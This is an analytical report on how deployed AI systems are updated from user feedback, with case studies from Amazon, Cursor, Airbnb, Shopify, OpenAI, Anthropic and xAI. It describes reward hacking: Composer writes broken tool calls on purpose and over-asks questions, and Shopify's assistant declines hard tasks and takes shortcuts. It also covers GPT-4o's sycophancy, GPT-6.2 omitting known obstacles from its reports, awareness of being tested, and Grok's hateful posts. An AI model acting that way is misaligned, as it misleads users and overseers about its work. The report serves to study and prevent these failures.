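The 2022 version compares success rates with and without each rewrite to estimate the probability that the rewrite does better than leaving the request alone. When that probability is high, the system credits the success to the rewrite and keeps it. When it is low, the system largely ignores the rewrite and links the original request to what the user said next. In nearly six weeks of A/B testing across six languages, this reduced failures by 22.73% (German) to 31.22% (French) compared with the earlier method.

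The new version still reacted slowly when a popular rewrite suddenly stopped working, because the rewrite's past successes could outweigh its new failures until there were about as many failures as successes. Amazon relied on separate, more frequent checks to limit the damage.

### Limiting how much each update can change

Amazon's researchers also looked for a way to stop an update from changing too much at once. In *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*, Kachuee and Lee (2022) studied the part of a voice assistant that chooses which app should handle a request. They measured how closely a new version matched the old one by

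1 − ½ Σ |new probability − old probability|,

where the sum runs over the apps that could handle the request. If the old version chose one music app 90% of the time and another 10%, and the new version chose them 80% and 20% of the time, the score would be 1 − ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 90%.

A developer can set different limits for different subjects on how often a new version matches the old one. In one set of tests, the two had to match at least 99% of the time for shopping, home automation and notifications, where a mistake could be expensive or annoying. The range was 90% to 97% for music and 80% to 95% for general knowledge, and the upper limits forced the system to try some new choices. The minimum for everything else was 98%.

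During training, the method penalizes the new version for going outside these limits and adjusts the size of the penalty. On saved data, this reduced violations by 78% on average across subjects, compared with training without limits. It also lowered the estimated reward, a measure of user satisfaction, from 89.45% to 88.41%.

In the live test, Kachuee and Lee used a single 99% limit for all subjects, so the separate limits for each subject remain untested on live users. For a week, they compared about three million customers on the new version with three million on the old one. The two versions made the same choice 99.11% of the time, and the reward rose by 0.19%.

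Such limits block improvements as well as regressions, so to fix a serious fault in shopping, a developer would have to relax the limit there. They also apply to only one update at a time. Thirty updates that each change 1% of decisions could together change up to 30%, so a developer should compare each new version with one from a month or more earlier.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Alexa's rewrites changed a table, which is easy to edit. Cursor updates its models' weights almost as freely. The editor has been called Grok Build since late 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

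Cursor first trained its Tab feature this way. According to Jackson and colleagues, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit came from showing them fewer unwanted ones.

In March 2026, the company said it used the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out whole requests by reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson and colleagues explain that developers usually train coding models on simulated tasks, but that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. The company therefore collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from real conversations with the current checkpoint, turns users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint on several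 test sets, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if the tests show no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

With such a short cycle, Cursor rarely has to train on answers from older checkpoints. Developers can reuse older answers by giving more weight to choices that the new model is more likely to make than the old one was, as Kachuee and Lee did. But if the old version chose an app 2% of the time and the new one would choose it 40% of the time, each recorded success counts 20 times, and a few lucky results can push the update in the wrong direction. Jackson and colleagues say that even with fresh answers, the rewards are noisy and the model needs large batches to improve.

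The company reports these results from an A/B test of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's project | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

The improvements are small, and the company gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The shorter delay may also account for some of the fall in complaints.

An A/B test this sensitive would need too many conversations to run on every checkpoint. If 10% of conversations normally include a dissatisfied message, detecting a 3.13% relative fall takes about 142,000 conversations per group. If ten checkpoints contributed equally to that fall, detecting the effect of one would take about 14 million per group. The regression tests therefore have to catch most bad checkpoints, and A/B tests can only confirm the combined benefit of many updates.

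### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer also learned to hack its reward, which means getting a better score without doing what the developer wanted. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

To read a file or run a command, Composer writes a tool call in a fixed format. Cursor originally left conversations with invalid tool calls out of the training data. Composer learned to write a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because it would then receive no negative reward. For example, if success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 30% chance of success, trying earns an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while a broken call earns nothing. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

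In the other case, Composer began asking users to clarify their requests instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some of these questions were useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the share of conversations with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

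Cursor had deliberately set the reward for doing nothing to zero in its Tab feature, where showing nothing is often right because the user hasn't asked for a suggestion. The rule made Tab less distracting, but it made Composer less useful because Composer's users have asked for something.

### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to go unchallenged when a model learns from real users. In a simulation, they say, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users want to get something done and will object, which alerts developers to the flaw.

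Cursor's own examples give this only limited support. The broken tool calls occurred in conversations with real users, but Cursor had removed those conversations before they could affect the reward. Cursor found the problem with the questions through monitoring, and doesn't mention complaints. In both cases the model exploited a gap between what users experienced and what the reward measured.

The same kind of hack appears without real users. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* describes training an assistant for shop owners with rewards from model judges. The assistant learned to explain why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult tasks, much as Composer learned to ask questions. It also took shortcuts, such as searching customers' tags for "enabled" when asked for customers whose account status was "enabled". A shop owner might not notice that the list was wrong.

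Shopify found these hacks and updated its judges and automatic checks. After that, the model trained with reinforcement learning produced conversations as good as, but no better than, those from a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Cursor also found reward hacking when it trained Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks that involved rebuilding deleted features. Developers can therefore catch reward hacking in simulations too, if they look at more than the score.

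Real users' reactions help most against reward hacks that annoy them, provided those reactions affect the reward. They help little against hacks that please users or mistakes users can't see, like those the agents made in Kongsilp's experiments.

### Support staff who correct the model as they work

Airbnb avoided part of this problem by collecting feedback from people who knew the right answer. Its system suggests replies for customer-support staff, who decide what to send. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 40 staff in the United States. For each case, the system offered two replies. The staff chose the better one, said whether they would use it and why, marked which retrieved documents were relevant, and listed any missing information.

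The staff labelled about 11 cases each per day, so 40 of them could label 5,000 in about 12 working days. The new process cut the time for each model update from three months to weeks. Under the old process, annotators had worked through saved conversations in spreadsheets and other tools.

Before training, Airbnb removed examples where the label didn't match what the staff member had done, such as when they preferred one reply but sent the other. A model judge also removed examples that didn't follow the instructions. This filter discarded 14.3% of the examples for the search models and 34.5% of those for the model that writes replies.

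The retrained system found 70.8% of the relevant documents, up from 63.4%, and its replies were correct 88.2% of the time, up from 85.1%. Staff used its suggestions 4.5% more often. However, training on feedback collected the old way had already produced about half of the gains in search and correctness. The test cases also came from the new process, which may have favoured the models trained on feedback from that process.

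Preferences alone are a risky training signal, and a reply that staff are willing to send to a customer is better evidence than one they only prefer to the alternative. In one comparison at Airbnb, training on the replies that staff preferred raised the helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the score for citing the right documents from 0.123 to 0.109. When Airbnb used only preferred replies that staff had also adopted, helpfulness reached 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137.

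Staff labelled missing information more accurately when they did it during the case (76.5%) than afterwards (63.9%). For the other labels, waiting made almost no difference to accuracy, so busy teams can fill those in later.

Zhao and colleagues also found that mixing old and new examples gave better search results than training only on new ones, even on recent cases. They warn that the trial was short and that staff might tire of labelling.

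### Shopify's weekly and daily cycles

Shopify has described two newer systems in its assistant for shop owners. One turns a request in plain English into an automated workflow, such as sending an email when stock runs low. Shopify trained a model for this on invented requests based on workflows that shop owners had already built. On 300 test cases, the model did as well as the existing system, which used another company's model.

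Shopify then gave the new model to only 1% of traffic, and shop owners switched on its workflows 35% less often than the old system's. The model had passed its tests, but they left out much of what people asked for, such as changes to existing workflows. Email workflows alone caused 25% of the failures. Shopify added examples of these requests and closed the gap in two weeks.

Shopify now retrains the model every week. A model judge scores recent conversations, and a conversation goes into the training data if it scores high and the shop owner switched on the workflow. Shopify found that the activation rate was too noisy to use as the main target, since people leave workflows off for many reasons, so it trains towards the judge's score and checks that activations don't fall.

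The other system answers questions about a shop's data, such as which products are almost out of stock. Here Shopify learns mainly from failures. Each day, several models criticise conversations that the judge scored poorly, and another model combines their criticisms into one instruction. The assistant answers again with that instruction, and Shopify adds the new answer to the training data if the judge approves it. Human experts correct the cases that still fail. Shopify then retrains on old and new examples together to limit forgetting, and estimates that using its own model would reduce an annual cost of $27 million to about $1 million.

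The judge finds the failures, approves the repairs and supplies the reward, so an error it can't recognise could pass through all three steps. Shopify checks whether the judge would have predicted the results of past A/B tests, and whether its score falls when engineers deliberately make the assistant worse. Both are good checks, but they need to continue after training starts, because the model may learn to exploit the judge, as its predecessor did.

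### What makes fast cycles possible

| System | Signal | Threshold for learning | Interval | Release test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa rewrites | Rephrased, interrupted and abandoned requests | Minimum number of customers and interactions, not published | Daily | A/B test at launch, then a Z-test for each rewrite | Over 30% fewer failures |
| Composer | Edits kept, dissatisfied messages | Large batches, size not published | About 5 hours | Regression tests; A/B test of the overall gain | 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages |
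| Airbnb support | Choices and corrections by staff | Clear preference that passes review | Weeks | Saved cases | Suggestions used 4.5% more often |
| Shopify workflows | Activation and judge's score | Workflow switched on and high score | Weekly | 1% of traffic for the first version; judge and activation rate since | 35% gap closed in two weeks |
| Shopify data questions | Judge's score and repaired answers | Repair approved by the judge or a human expert | Daily | Judge's score | Estimated 96% lower cost |

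The companies measured different things, so the results can't show which system is best. All the results come from developers' own reports of systems that worked, and a company whose model got worse each week would have little reason to report it. None of the reports compares a fast schedule with a slow one using the same feedback, so they show that frequent updates are possible but not that updating every five hours is better than updating every week.

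These systems get feedback quickly, which is one advantage that other developers' systems may lack. Alexa's users rephrased their requests within 45 seconds, and Composer's users usually respond within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to slow as coding models take on longer tasks, although each reaction should then give more information about the finished work.

The tasks are also narrow, and users' actions in the product are a better sign of whether an answer was useful than ratings are. For example, a listener lets a song keep playing, a programmer keeps code in a project, or a shop owner switches on a workflow.

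Updates also take little work. Amazon only had to replace entries in a table. Shopify's workflow model takes 12 hours to train. Cursor started from an openly available model and used another company's training infrastructure, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. By the square-root formula, updates that take so little work justify short intervals, provided that regressions are also rare.

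Each company also has some protection against the gradual decline that Kongsilp found in models trained every night. Airbnb and Shopify keep old examples in the training data, and Cursor runs regression tests on each checkpoint. Amazon rebuilt its table from recent logs each day, so a bad entry didn't permanently damage the underlying models.

An assistant that advises tenants about their leases has few of these advantages. Retraining it every night would mostly teach it which answers sounded convincing. Its developer could still make daily corrections to the documents it retrieves, and retrain it only once lawyers had checked enough answers for a batch.

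## Case reports: when rewards taught ChatGPT the wrong habits

Cursor's rewards led Composer to ask too many questions, and OpenAI has had two similar failures in ChatGPT. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter its users. From late 2025, a different reward led OpenAI's models to mention goblins. OpenAI has published an account of each case.

### How several good changes made a worse model

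OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. For each update, it tested many small training changes separately, combined them in one model, and tested that model before release. The April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory from earlier conversations, and more recent data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

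According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new model complimented people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

A made-up example shows how changes that seem harmless on their own can add up. Suppose the old rewards score a candid answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and two changes each cut this lead by 0.12. With only one change, the candid answer still leads by 0.08, so training favours it. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.04, and training makes flattery more common. An engineer who tested the changes separately and checked only which answer scored higher would see no problem. Measuring the lead would show that each change had cut it by more than half.

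OpenAI's review missed the flattery at every stage. No test in the release process measured it, although some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but mainly to track progress.

The update did well in the A/B test, but the test wasn't an independent check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had just become a training reward.

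OpenAI also has experienced employees talk to each new model before release. Some of them thought this one felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and flattery wasn't on the list of things to look for. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to their impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The developer Simon Willison considers that decision OpenAI's biggest mistake in the case.

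Some tester will probably dislike almost any new version, so a tester's vague unease shouldn't always stop a release. But it is a good reason to look closer, which takes little effort. OpenAI could have shown the testers pairs of answers about personal decisions and asked which model flattered more. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) said that a flattering model may also drop a correct answer when the user challenges it. Engineers can test for this by asking questions with known answers, objecting to the correct replies, and counting how often the model abandons them.

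### The release, the patch and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Free users got the old version back first, according to BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed*.

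About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and the full release took only a day or so. A slower release would have exposed fewer of them to the model, but it might not have changed OpenAI's decision, because the small group in the A/B test had already tried the model and liked it.

The rollback removed the update's changes to memory and its more recent data along with the flattery, because they were all in the same weights. OpenAI also couldn't take back advice the model had already given. Willison told Fortune that people might make "meaningful life decisions" based on advice that was only meant to make them feel good.

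The rollback did not prove that the earlier version was free of flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time before the update. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, asked what tests for flattery would have found and whether the problem was solved.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

OpenAI's first explanation, in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short, and a fuller one followed a few days later. Between them, the company promised to:

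- treat deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results are good
- add tests for flattery, and improve its other saved tests and its A/B tests
- give more weight to employees' hands-on testing
- let interested users try some new versions before release
- announce even small updates and describe their known limitations
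- give long-term satisfaction more weight when it learns from feedback
- let users choose from several personalities.

The clearest progress is in testing. OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. The one for GPT-5.4 Thinking includes tests for deceptive behaviour that the company had seen in GPT-5.1, such as needless requests for confirmation. From a sample of ordinary conversations, OpenAI also estimated that about 47 in 100,000 of the model's answers would violate its harassment policy. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in 2026, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, much as in Deployment Simulation. The new model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these figures measures flattery, but they come from the kind of realistic test that OpenAI lacked in April 2025.

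In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes alignment tests that can block a model before even its own employees use it, which is earlier than the company had promised. But OpenAI introduced these tests along with protections against hacking and other harmful actions, so they don't show that it would block a release over an unpleasant personality.

OpenAI has also become more open about faults. Its release notes reported the o4-mini rollback in June 2025, and it disclosed a new weakness in GPT-6.2 when it released the model. Other promises are harder to check. The GPT-5.6 preview doesn't count as the promised trial for interested users, because only selected partners could take part. Outsiders can't see how much weight the company gives to its testers or to users' long-term satisfaction.

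OpenAI did let users choose a personality, and training one of these personalities led to the goblins.

### A personality that liked goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become too familiar. Engineers began checking for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

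GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often, and this time the engineers compared personalities. One, called Nerdy, had a system prompt telling the model to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in other responses.

The playful prompt explained part of this, but a third of the mentions came from responses without it. OpenAI therefore looked at the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

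Comparing answers to the same task is fairer, because fantasy stories might otherwise score well for some other reason and happen to contain goblins. The answers with goblins may still have been funnier in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the humour. This makes little difference to the developer, because the reward makes goblins more common in either case.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit also appeared without it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions per 10,000 answers rose from 100 to 300 with the prompt, they might rise from one to three without it. The model uses the same weights under every prompt, so making a word more likely after one prompt can make it more likely after others.

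Reused training data could then strengthen the habit. Developers often use a model's own answers for supervised fine-tuning. If the reward favours playful answers and some of those mention goblins, the next training set will contain goblins too. Fine-tuning on that set teaches the model to mention goblins even without the Nerdy prompt or the reward. The model then mentions them more often, and some of its new answers may go into another training set.

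OpenAI found many uses of the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal habits, while most uses of "frog" were appropriate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Removing its prompt reduced mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking but didn't stop the habit from reaching the next model. GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 had without it.

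For later training, the company removed the reward and filtered out data that contained the creature words. It needed both changes, because the old data would still have taught the habit without the filter, and the reward would have produced more goblins if it had stayed in place. However, a word filter is crude and can also remove legitimate examples, such as answers to questions about pigeons. The check on frogs shows why somebody should look at examples before deleting them.

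These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tried the model in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt instead of restarting training, which would have been hard to justify for a mostly harmless habit. The instruction is easy to undo, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it.

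An earlier diagnosis might have made the instruction unnecessary. In November 2025 OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT used the words, but it found the link with Nerdy only after releasing GPT-5.4. When a habit suddenly becomes more common, developers should immediately compare how often it appears across personalities, products and languages, even if it seems trivial. This takes little time, and the cause is much easier to fix if they find it before the next training run begins.

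### A fault that OpenAI knew about before release

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026 with a fault that its own tests had found. According to the company's summary, relayed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, an agent that couldn't find one of the files it needed might deliver its analysis without mentioning this. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers such behaviour in a section called "Blocker Deception".

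OpenAI patched the fault by adding instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The instructions are part of Codex, so a company building its own product on the same models would have to write and test similar ones.

User feedback is a poor way to find this fault. Any user can notice a goblin, but one who doesn't know that a file was missing may even thank the agent, as Kongsilp's simulated customers did. Developers have to test for the fault by giving the agent a task with an obstacle and checking whether it reports the obstacle.

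OpenAI had promised to consider deception as a reason to block a release, which is weaker than promising to block every release in which deception gets worse. This release went ahead despite a measured increase in one kind of deception.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, is more worried than OpenAI about the unchanged results. He expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that safety is getting worse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra reports obstacles more carefully when it suspects a test, the Codex instructions could help less in real use than they did in tests.

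OpenAI has left some other complaints for later training. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that the company has more work to do on making the models "nice to work with" and will prioritise this in upcoming releases. Mowshowitz describes users' reactions to Astra as mostly negative. He thinks the model is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If he is right, this fault resembles the flattery in GPT-4o, except that the reward came from an AI grader instead of the thumbs-up button.

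### How far to trust OpenAI's explanations

A company's own account is usually good evidence of what it did and when. OpenAI has the training records, and it had little to gain from admitting that it released an update despite its testers' doubts. Outsiders could also see the release, the complaints and the return of the old model.

OpenAI wrote that it had not proactively announced the GPT-4o update because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle. But BGR reports that Altman announced the update on X that Friday and said it had "improved both intelligence and personality".

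OpenAI's account is weaker evidence of what caused the problem. The company called its explanation an early assessment and published it only a week after the release. In its first post it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and in its second it blamed the combined effect of several changes. Both could be true, but a developer who believed the first explanation would give ratings less weight, while one who believed the second would do more testing of changes together.

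It isn't clear how new the ratings signal was. OpenAI's first post describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of training its models. The second describes the signal as an additional reward introduced with the update, and Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have used ratings this way before.

OpenAI could measure how much each change contributed to the flattery by training eight versions of the model, one for each combination of including or omitting the ratings signal, the memory changes and the more recent data. This would be expensive, and the company's two posts report no such test. The experiments in which models learned to manipulate simulated users make the ratings a plausible cause, but they can't show how much of GPT-4o's flattery came from the ratings.

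The evidence on the goblins is better, because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks and tracked the words through training. The result could still be due to chance, since the company picked out one reward signal after looking at the results. It doesn't give the number of datasets, but 76.2% could mean 16 out of 21. If the datasets were independent, a reward with no bias for or against goblins would favour them in at least 16 of 21 about 1.3% of the time. With ten such rewards, the chance that at least one would do so is about one in eight. But a coincidence is unlikely, because the reward that stood out was the one for the Nerdy personality, which ChatGPT's responses had already pointed to.

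Neither case shows how often rewards cause bad habits. Companies are more likely to write about faults the public has already noticed, and habits nobody has traced to a reward don't appear in any account. Other developers can use these cases to decide what to test for, but not to estimate their own risk.

### What each kind of fix achieved

| Fix | What it achieved | What it left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: edited system prompt | A quick response on the Sunday night; no published measure of its effect | Weights that still favoured flattery |
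| GPT-4o: rollback | The earlier model back in about 24 hours | Any flattery in the earlier model; OpenAI also lost the update's improvements |
| Goblins: Nerdy withdrawn | Fewer mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking | A habit that reached GPT-5.5 through training |
| Goblins: instruction in Codex | A way to suppress the habit without retraining GPT-5.5 | The habit in the weights |
| Goblins: reward removed and data filtered | Removal of the known causes from later training | GPT-5.5, which was already in training; no published results for later models |
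| GPT-6.2: instructions in Codex | Substantially fewer omitted obstacles | The tendency in the weights, and in products without the instructions |

OpenAI could curb the flattery by rolling back a single update, because that update had made it much worse. Mentions of goblins had increased over several models, so removing them by rollback would have meant returning to a model from before GPT-5.1 and losing months of other improvements. A fault that builds up gradually therefore usually has to wait for retraining, with a patch in the meantime if it does enough harm.

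Retraining works only if the developer also removes the cause from the data. That is much easier with a record of which model wrote each training example and which rewards that model was trained on. Without that record, engineers have to search for the symptoms word by word and may miss a habit nobody has thought to look for.

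## Case reports: complaints traced to prompts, settings and serving code

OpenAI had to change its training to remove the goblins, but many complaints about a model are not caused by its weights. Twice between August 2025 and April 2026, large numbers of users complained that Claude had gotten worse. Anthropic traced the 2025 complaints to its serving code and the 2026 ones to changes in Claude Code, its coding tool, and fixed both problems without retraining.

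### Three serving bugs at once

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each kind needs its own adjustments. In early August 2025, users began reporting worse answers, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the reports had become more frequent, and found three overlapping bugs.

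| Bug | Active | What went wrong | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | August 5 to September 16 on Anthropic's own service | Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Word selection | Late August to September 12 | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

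The routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which accidentally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of requests.

It also affected some people far more than others. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next messages usually went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, while the rest saw nothing wrong, so the reports contradicted each other.

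The word selection bug appeared after Anthropic removed an old patch. Several chips share the work of choosing each word, and some of their calculations were more precise than others, so they could produce different results for which word was most probable. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. Before deleting an old patch, engineers should run a broad set of tests as well as the case it was written for.

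The bug was hard to reproduce because it depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

### Why tests and complaints didn't reveal the cause

Anthropic had used benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and canaries, but its evaluations didn't show the decline users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding test that checks only the finished program will pass a model that made an odd error and then corrected it, even though a user would have noticed the error.

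The small share of affected requests also made the problem hard to see. Suppose users dislike 5% of ordinary answers and 20% of misrouted ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall share of disliked answers rises only from 5% to 5.12%, and an A/B test would need about 520,000 answers per group to detect the change. If 16% are misrouted, the share rises to 7.4%, and the test would need about 1,600 per group. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would take only about 73 answers from each, but engineers can do this only if the system records which server produced each answer.

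Records of the server, software version and settings behind each complaint would also have partly made up for Anthropic's limits on engineers' access to conversations, which are strictest for conversations that users haven't reported. With such records, engineers can narrow the search for a cause without reading the conversation.

The delay after August 29 was probably the easiest to avoid. Complaints rose sharply that day, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to its load-balancing change, because the change seemed routine and the company had no clear way to match reports to recent changes.

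Anthropic never reproduced the word selection bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code there anyway. This was sensible because the rollback was easy and the possible harm was significant. Afterwards, the company added a test for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

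### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 and published its findings on April 23. The company quickly established that its API was working normally, which suggested that the faults were in the coding tool. Internal use and testing didn't reproduce them at first, and each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints again looked like a general decline.

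On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because users had complained that Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning sometimes ran so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, so it restored high effort as the default after about five weeks.

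The second change, on March 26, was meant to make it faster and cheaper to resume an old session. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. Claude Code was supposed to delete the older reasoning once if a session had been idle for over an hour, but a bug made it repeat the deletion at every later turn. The bug made Claude forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic thinks it also used up people's usage limits faster.

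Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause, partly because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle. A test that always starts a fresh session would never find it. Such sessions may not be rare in real use, though Anthropic called this a corner case. Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when the report came out, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

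The new Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so on April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding a regression. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations, and performance fell by 3% on one of them. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days in use.

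Users can sometimes measure such a decline themselves. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first. Anthropic's report doesn't confirm everything in that analysis, but the pattern fits the causes Anthropic found. Developers could track the same behaviour in their own logs without knowing whether each answer was right.

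### Finding the harmful line in a prompt

Anthropic identified the word limit by ablation, which means removing prompt lines one at a time. The engineers did the same with the bookkeeper's request, but Anthropic compared scores on whole evaluations instead of the answer to a single request.

Because lines in a prompt can interact, engineers should test a suspect line both in the full prompt and in a nearly empty one. If it causes the problem only in the full prompt, they should look for a second line that contributes.

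Ablation can require a lot of testing. Suppose a line lowers the success rate from 70% to 67%. Detecting this takes about 3,800 runs with the line and as many without it, so testing each of 40 lines separately would take more than 150,000 runs. Using the same tasks for each version reduces the number. Engineers can also remove half the lines at a time, narrowing the search to the half that contains the fault, which would take about six rounds. This works only if a single line is responsible.

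Anthropic mentions a drop on only one evaluation and gives no margin of error, so the result could be due to chance. However, the drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance less likely. The drop in Opus 4.6, the older model, also helps separate the effect of the instruction from that of the new model. Anthropic had released the instruction together with Opus 4.7, so the date of the complaints couldn't show which was at fault.

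### What Anthropic promised to change

After the Claude Code case, Anthropic promised to:

- run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continue to test the effect of each line
- apply instructions meant for one model only to that model
- have more of its staff use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public
- improve its automated code reviewer
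- add soak periods, broader evaluations and gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude less capable.

A soak period keeps a change in limited use before a wider release, so that slow faults can appear. It would help catch a bug like the one in idle sessions, provided the testers leave sessions open. It would have helped less with the word limit, which had already been through weeks of testing before broader evaluations revealed the fault. A gradual rollout with a control group would have suited the change in reasoning effort, because users noticed the loss soon after release.

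The automated reviewer is promising but unproven. When Anthropic later ran it on the faulty code and the related files, it found the idle-session bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. The test covered only one known bug, and the company doesn't say how often the reviewer flags sound code.

Anthropic's promises from 2025 did not prevent the 2026 case. Continuous tests of the live models could have missed it even if they worked perfectly, because the faults were in Claude Code and the API was unaffected. Developers therefore need to test the whole product as well as the model behind it.

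### Discarded instructions in Grok's prompt

On July 8, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to code outside the model had accidentally added discarded instructions to Grok's prompt late the previous evening. The instructions remained there for 16 hours, until xAI switched the chatbot off on X.

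xAI used ablation to find three harmful lines in Grok's prompt. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the reply, and the third told it to answer like a human and keep the reply engaging. Together they led Grok to go along with hateful posts in a thread. An instruction to match the user's tone would cause no trouble on polite posts, so tests of it need to include hostile ones.

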